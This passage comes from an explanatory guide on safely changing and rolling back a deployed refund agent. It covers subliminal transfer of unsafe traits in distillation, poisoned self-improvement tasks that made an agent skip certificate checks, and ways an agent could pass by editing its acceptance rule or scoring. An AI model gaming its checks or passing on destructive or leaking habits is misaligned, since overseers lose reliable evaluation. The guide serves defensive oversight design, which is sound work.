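The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that partly explains why. If two copies start with the same weights and one takes a small training step, training the other to imitate it moves that copy in a similar direction, or at least not in the opposite one, whatever the examples are about. This creates a risk for rollback because the restored agent and the faulty one share the same original weights. The risk comes from training on the transcripts, since the student did not pick up the trait when it only read the data in its prompt.

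Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a case closer to the refund agent. They trained an agent to delete things too readily, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing files. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a new agent on the rest. In a simulated environment, the new agent permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its tasks, compared with 6.4% for the original model. An agent trained on similar data from a teacher without the deletion habit scored 11.2%, so the format of the data explains only a small part of the rise.

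A second model checked the remaining plans but removed only one of 1,200, and the new agents were no safer. However, the results varied a lot between training runs. In a simpler test, agents from three otherwise identical runs chose deletion first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. The agents also mostly obeyed when the prompt forbade deletion, which suggests that explicit limits on refunds would still help.

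The effect may not be general. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt it had trained on, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with a usual rate of 8.9%. These limits would not protect the refund agent much, because the shop trains LoRA adapters and uses nearly the same prompt in training and in service.

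Removing only the bad steps from a transcript may not be enough. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tool-use transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured how often the trained model leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Transcripts with harmful actions | 24.9% |
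| The same transcripts with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless transcripts written from scratch | 15.5% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

The two models here came from different companies, so a shared starting point isn't always necessary. The test used a single scenario, and none of the trained models schemed in a separate set of tests, so the harm may be narrow. Judging by the figures, it is still better to have the restored agent write new transcripts than to clean the old ones. Since even the harmless transcripts raised the leaking rate, the shop also has to test any model it trains on the new transcripts.

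The tests should also look for behaviour related to the original fault. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models one of 30 preferences at a time, such as a favourite colour. Training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Related preferences gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental settings. Some other preference gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of tests, but this is weak evidence because, with 29 other preferences, it would happen about 97% of the time by chance. For the refund agent, a habit of falsely claiming to have checked deliveries might reappear as false claims about stock or return dates.

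Researchers had deliberately given all these teachers strong traits. A fault that shows up in a few conversations out of a hundred would probably be passed on less. But the shop can't tell from the transcripts whether the fault has been passed on, and setting aside a few weeks of them takes little effort.

### A procedure for the refund adapter

1. **Stop the writes.** As when undoing a bad record, stop memory writes, send missing-parcel cases to a person and save the evidence, which now includes the faulty weights. Also pause all training jobs and the collection of transcripts for training.

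2. **Reload the whole release.** Load the weights, adapters, tokenizer, quantization, prompt and serving settings that the shop saved together. Restore the monitors' old thresholds as well, because the shop adjusted them to the faulty version's activations. Clear the attention caches and end open sessions.

3. **Verify the files.** Compute a hash of each file and compare it with the one recorded at release. This would catch a damaged file or one that somebody had silently replaced. Keep the recorded hashes where neither the agent nor the person doing the rollback can edit them. A matching file on disk doesn't prove that every server has loaded it, so also run the fixed-prompt comparison on each server, as after a steering trial.

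4. **Rerun the suite.** Compare the results with those from when this version was last in use. Add cases for the new fault, such as a customer who asks whether the agent has really checked. The old version may have the same fault in a milder form.

5. **Quarantine what the faulty version produced.** Set aside its transcripts, summaries and memories, along with any examples it wrote or graded. Label them with the version that made them. Then list every model that has trained on any of this material, including smaller models and the gift-card adapter. Retrain those from clean data where possible, and test the others for the fault and for related behaviour.

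6. **Return to normal in stages.** Give the restored agent a small share of the conversations first. Turn memory and training back on last, and repeat the tests for the old fault after the next training run.

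## Choosing among the three and approving the result

The usual rule is to start with the easily reversed change that takes the least work, and to move to a more lasting one only if it does better on the same test cases. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives a practical reason: every weight update needs training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and it may make the model lose abilities it had before.

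### The Tantular Cyber ladder

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, turn this rule into a written protocol. Their program, Tantular Cyber, runs on the user's computer and looks for security flaws in source code. Ordinary scanners determine which flaws are reported, and a small language model's only role is to explain them in Indonesian. The explanations are the weak part, since only 57% were grounded, meaning that everything they cited from the code was in the evidence the model received.

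The protocol has four rungs:

| Rung | Change | When the protocol allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt or decoding settings | Always |
| 2 | The evidence and context the model receives | When the failure concerns what the model sees |
| 3 | A LoRA adapter | When rungs 1 and 2 are not enough, and the training data is licensed and properly split |
| 4 | A direct edit to the weights | When the team has reproduced a published edit, has an editable copy of the weights, and the new edit beats rungs 1 and 3 |

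Every type of change is tested on the same cases, with the same random seeds and pass conditions, so a weight edit can't score higher than a prompt edit just because its cases were easier.

Ghifiardi and Rachman tested one change from the first rung, a shorter prompt, on 80 explanations. The grounding rate rose from 0.56 to 0.72, but the advice on fixing the flaw got worse in 12 of the paired explanations and better in none. Their rule for adopting a change allowed a net loss of at most one on that check, so they rejected the prompt.

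Part of the gain also came from the scoring, which left out 8 explanations from the shorter prompt that cited nothing. Of the other 72, 52 were grounded, which gives 0.72, but 52 out of all 80 is 0.65. The refund agent could similarly improve its score by passing every hard case to a person, if the shop counted only the cases the agent decided itself.

In another test, Ollama, the software that served the models, automatically switched two of them to new weight files partway through the run. No one noticed, and the report listed only the files in use at the start. Ghifiardi and Rachman now treat the affected results as exploratory. They plan to record a hash of the model before and after each response and to exclude any response during which it changes. A shop that rents its model can't hash it, but it can log the version that the provider reports and repeat its fixed prompts at the start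 and end of each test.

The protocol also separates four roles:

- The **proposer**, which may be a program, sees only the development cases and has no access to the live system.
- The **operator** runs approved jobs and records versions and costs.
- The **evaluator** keeps the held-out cases and the scoring.
- The **release owner** decides whether to adopt the change, and can't be the only reviewer of their own work.

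Separate accounts and storage permissions enforce these limits. A small shop may not have four people to spare, but whoever writes the new refund rule should at least have no access to the hidden cases.

Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run the improvement loop. No fine-tuned or edited Tantular model exists, and their quality figures come from 33 synthetic programs. Their rejection of the shorter prompt is good evidence that paired tests are useful, but there is no evidence yet that climbing the ladder produces a better model.

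The ladder needs some adjustment for other agents. It also has no rung for steering vectors. For the refund agent, they would probably belong between the second and third rungs, because a vector takes little effort to make but nobody can read it. The change that takes the least effort also isn't always the easiest to reverse, since a memory record can influence many later notes.

### When stored text is the wrong place to start

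Stored text lengthens every prompt, and *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this recurring cost with the one-time cost of training. The narrow refund record is about 65 tokens. At 100,000 calls a day and an assumed $1 per million tokens, it would cost about $6.50 a day, which is too little to justify training. Putting twenty old conversations of 2,000 tokens each in every prompt would instead cost the shop $4,000 a day, less any savings from caching.

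Retrieval can also fail. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the search more strongly, and that summarizing can remove the exact date or order number a later action needs. The refund record is short enough to load in every prompt, so the shop doesn't have to search for it.

Some abilities seem to need training before a better harness can help. *WHALE* (2026) compares changes to the harness with changes to the weights in two small models. On questions that required searching, improving the harness took far fewer trial runs to match the best result from training. In mathematics, a better harness helped only after the weights had changed.

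### Direct comparisons on the same tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison so far in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. One version kept successful past attempts in its prompt. Another updated an adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours the better of several attempts at the same task. The table gives success rates averaged over five task orders.

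| What the agent changed | Code repairs | File management | Laboratory measurements | Database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Stored attempts only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that stored attempts helped much more than training did, which supports starting with text. The average gain from adding training was small enough that it could be chance, though training improved the average under all four ways of storing attempts that they tried.

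The stored attempts made the model look things up less often. This saved time when it already knew the environment, but it also led the model to skip checks that the current task needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query. Adding GRPO brought back many of these checks. A shop that fills its refund agent's memory with successful refunds could therefore encourage the habit of skipping lookups that it wants to remove. A written rule that requires a lookup may not have this effect, but Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test written rules.

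*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared improving the harness with training an adapter on 72 held-out travel-planning tasks, scored from 0 to 1. For a model with 4 billion weights, the improved harness alone raised the score from 0.16 to 0.30, an adapter alone raised it to 0.29, and the two together raised it to 0.38. For a 9-billion-weight model, either change alone raised the score from 0.32 to about 0.45, and using both did no better. The adapters learned from transcripts that the agent had produced with the improved harness.

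Tian and colleagues suggest improving the harness when the agent gets stuck in loops or runs out of steps, and training the weights when it finishes but its plan is poor. Their web browsing results add an exception. Much of the harness's gain there came from showing the model the last two pages instead of one, and adapters trained on the resulting transcripts added nothing. Similarly, the refund agent has to look up whether a particular parcel arrived, because no adapter can supply that information.

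Sometimes stored text doesn't help at all. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent followed complex rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it out of them. The agent complied 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with past examples in its prompt and 75.2% after SDPO, the best kind of weight update. However, SDPO slightly lowered the average when Mirtaheri and colleagues used it alone. A customer who keeps arguing for a refund puts similar pressure on the shop's agent, so the shop should include such customers in its tests.

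An agent can also forget what it has stored as text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model, most of them on a changing series of tasks, and finds that none is best at everything. A method that rewrites the prompt raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when it moved on to biology. The same method was the best at learning facts that had recently changed, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. One training method's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

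All these experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 2 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may follow written rules more reliably. For now, adding text is a sensible first step when the agent lacks information or a rule that fits in a few sentences. Training is worth trying when the log shows that the rule was in the prompt and the agent still broke it.

### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

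Editing the acceptance rule can let a faulty version pass, just as editing the tests can. If the refund agent could change "no protected case may fail" to "at most ten may fail", the broad refund record might pass without being any less harmful.

MetaRSI, built by Tan and colleagues, does not let the agent change the final evaluator, the held-out tasks, the release rule or the record of resources used. One part of the system can change training data, another the harness and a third the weights. A model proposes each change, and fixed code checks that it stays within its permitted area. When the system revises the instructions of one of its own parts, the code also compares the actual edit with the declared one and rejects the edit if they differ. The refund agent would benefit from the same check, because an edit described as "clarify the refund rule" might also alter the rule on gift cards.

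Tan and colleagues also forbid training on data from before the latest harness change, because that data comes from a version of the agent no longer in use. If the shop adopts the refund record and later decides to train an adapter, it should first collect new transcripts.

A write-protected test can still be unsound. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned the tasks that a self-improving system learned from. The tasks used websites with untrusted security certificates, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean ones. The evaluator should therefore check where test cases come from, especially if customers can influence them.

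A check can also be only partly independent. In MetaRSI, the same model writes new training questions and then checks them without seeing its first answer. This prevents the model from copying that answer, but it can still make the same mistake twice.

### What the person approving the change needs to see

A person who sees only the proposer's evidence can do little more than check whether the proposer's argument is consistent. If the Tantular release owner had known only that grounding rose from 0.56 to 0.72, approving the prompt would have seemed reasonable. The paired results, however, included 12 explanations with worse advice.

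Even an accurate summary can leave out the main problem. Tian and colleagues used a model to propose harness edits from a package of evidence about each run. The package began with statistics on the harness's own controls and never broke down the plans' failures by scoring check. The 9-billion-weight agent submitted several drafts of the same plan in 25.5% of cases before the edits and 25.0% after. The scorer could detect this fault, but the package didn't mention it, so a human reviewer who relied on the same package would have missed it too.

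The evaluator should send results to the release owner without going through the proposer. The release owner needs the actual edit, every regression, the number of candidates tried and some full transcripts that the evaluator picked at random.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, which can issue refunds. A model from another company inspects live conversations, and an independent review confirms each failure before anyone acts on it. The system then works out whether the agent's model or something else, such as a tool or a written procedure, caused the failure. Only failures caused by the agent's model go into training. In simulated cases, the test checks the order system to see whether a refund was issued, because the agent's account could be wrong.

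A new version has to match the deployed one in simulation and inspection, perform acceptably in a live comparison with the older commercial model it is replacing, and get a person's approval. By the company's own measurements, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model.

Two results show why the approver needs more than one score. After its initial training, the model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained version but also had more confirmed failures. In a separate experiment, a common training method taught the model to hand customers to a person immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

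### What regulators ask for

**Medical devices in the United States.** A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorized, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, provided it follows the protocol. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found past and recent submissions often lacked the technical detail needed to judge a model's reliability or how it had changed.

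The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system already on the market undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance for a system that keeps learning don't count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations.

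Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its obligations cover only the modification.

Ordinary adapters are far below this threshold. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the refund adapter on 12 million, the adapter would use roughly a millionth of the computation. Hacker and Holweg, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, argue that the threshold could miss knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in the weights, as well as steering. The 16-number self-edit described earlier, which greatly raised a small model's score, would also be far below the threshold.

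The rule on high-risk systems has no such threshold, so a one-line change to a prompt could count as a substantial modification if it gave the system a new purpose. A shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, including later dates for the high-risk requirements, so anyone relying on these rules should check the current official texts.

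### The decision on the refund agent

The shop now has to choose a fix for the original fault, in which the agent refunds missing parcels without checking whether they arrived. It adds one more candidate, a few lines of code in the refund tool. The tool then issues a refund only if the agent has already looked up the delivery of that order in the same conversation. The code doesn't check the result of the lookup, so a customer who received a broken lamp can still get a refund.

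The evaluator runs every candidate on the same 400 cases. Half involve missing parcels, and the other half are protected cases that the current agent gets right. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Missing parcels handled correctly, of 200 | Protected cases broken, of 200 | Way back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 0 | – | Replace |
| Broad record | 184 | 57 | Restore the file | Reject |
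| Narrow record | 186 | 0 | Restore the file | Adopt, with the tool check |
| Narrow record and tool check | 197 | 0 | Restore the file and the code | **Adopt** |
| Steering vector | 171 | 6 | Stop adding it | Reject |
| Adapter | 198 | 3 | Unload it | Do not adopt for now |

The adapter and the narrow record with the tool check differed on five missing-parcel cases. The adapter was right on three and the record on two, which is no evidence that the adapter is better. The adapter also broke three protected cases, and the shop would have to certify its effects outside the declared scope. The record with the tool check is therefore the better choice.

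Their three remaining mistakes all sent a customer to a person when the carrier had reported the parcel lost. This delays a refund but doesn't cause an unjustified one. The evaluator then runs 299 new missing-parcel cases, and none ends in an unjustified refund, which meets the shop's 1% limit.

The shop should reconsider the adapter if live logs show the agent looking up deliveries and then ignoring the results, because the tool check can't prevent that. Until then, this one-page record covers the change:

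| Entry | Refund agent, change 14 |
|---|---|
| Fault | Refunds missing parcels without checking delivery; wrong in 120 of 200 test cases |
| Change | Adds the narrow refund record; the refund tool now requires a delivery lookup for the same order |
| Class | External artifacts, in force until someone removes them |
| When they load | The record in every prompt; the code at every refund |
| Intended scope | Claims that a parcel never arrived; other refunds need a lookup but follow the same policy |
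| Versions | Hashes of both files before and after; model version, prompt and settings used in the tests |
| Proposer | The agent wrote the record; an engineer wrote the tool check |
| Operator | A second engineer |
| Evaluator | The support lead, who keeps the hidden cases |
| Release owner | The shop's manager, who read both edits, all the failures and 20 random transcripts |
| Alternatives tested | Broad record, narrow record alone, steering vector, adapter |
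| Results | 197 of 200 missing parcels correct; no protected case broken; no unjustified refund in 299 new cases |
| Known fault | Sometimes sends a customer with a lost parcel to a person |
| Release | 1% of conversations for three days, then all of them |
| Stop if | The tool pays any refund without a lookup, or the share of cases passed to a person doubles |
| Way back | Restore both files, start new sessions, and review the memories and payments made since the release |
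| Legal check | No change to the model's weights; probably not a high-risk use in the EU; date and name of the person who checked |
| Retest | When the refund policy, the carrier's status codes or the model changes, and after six months in any case |
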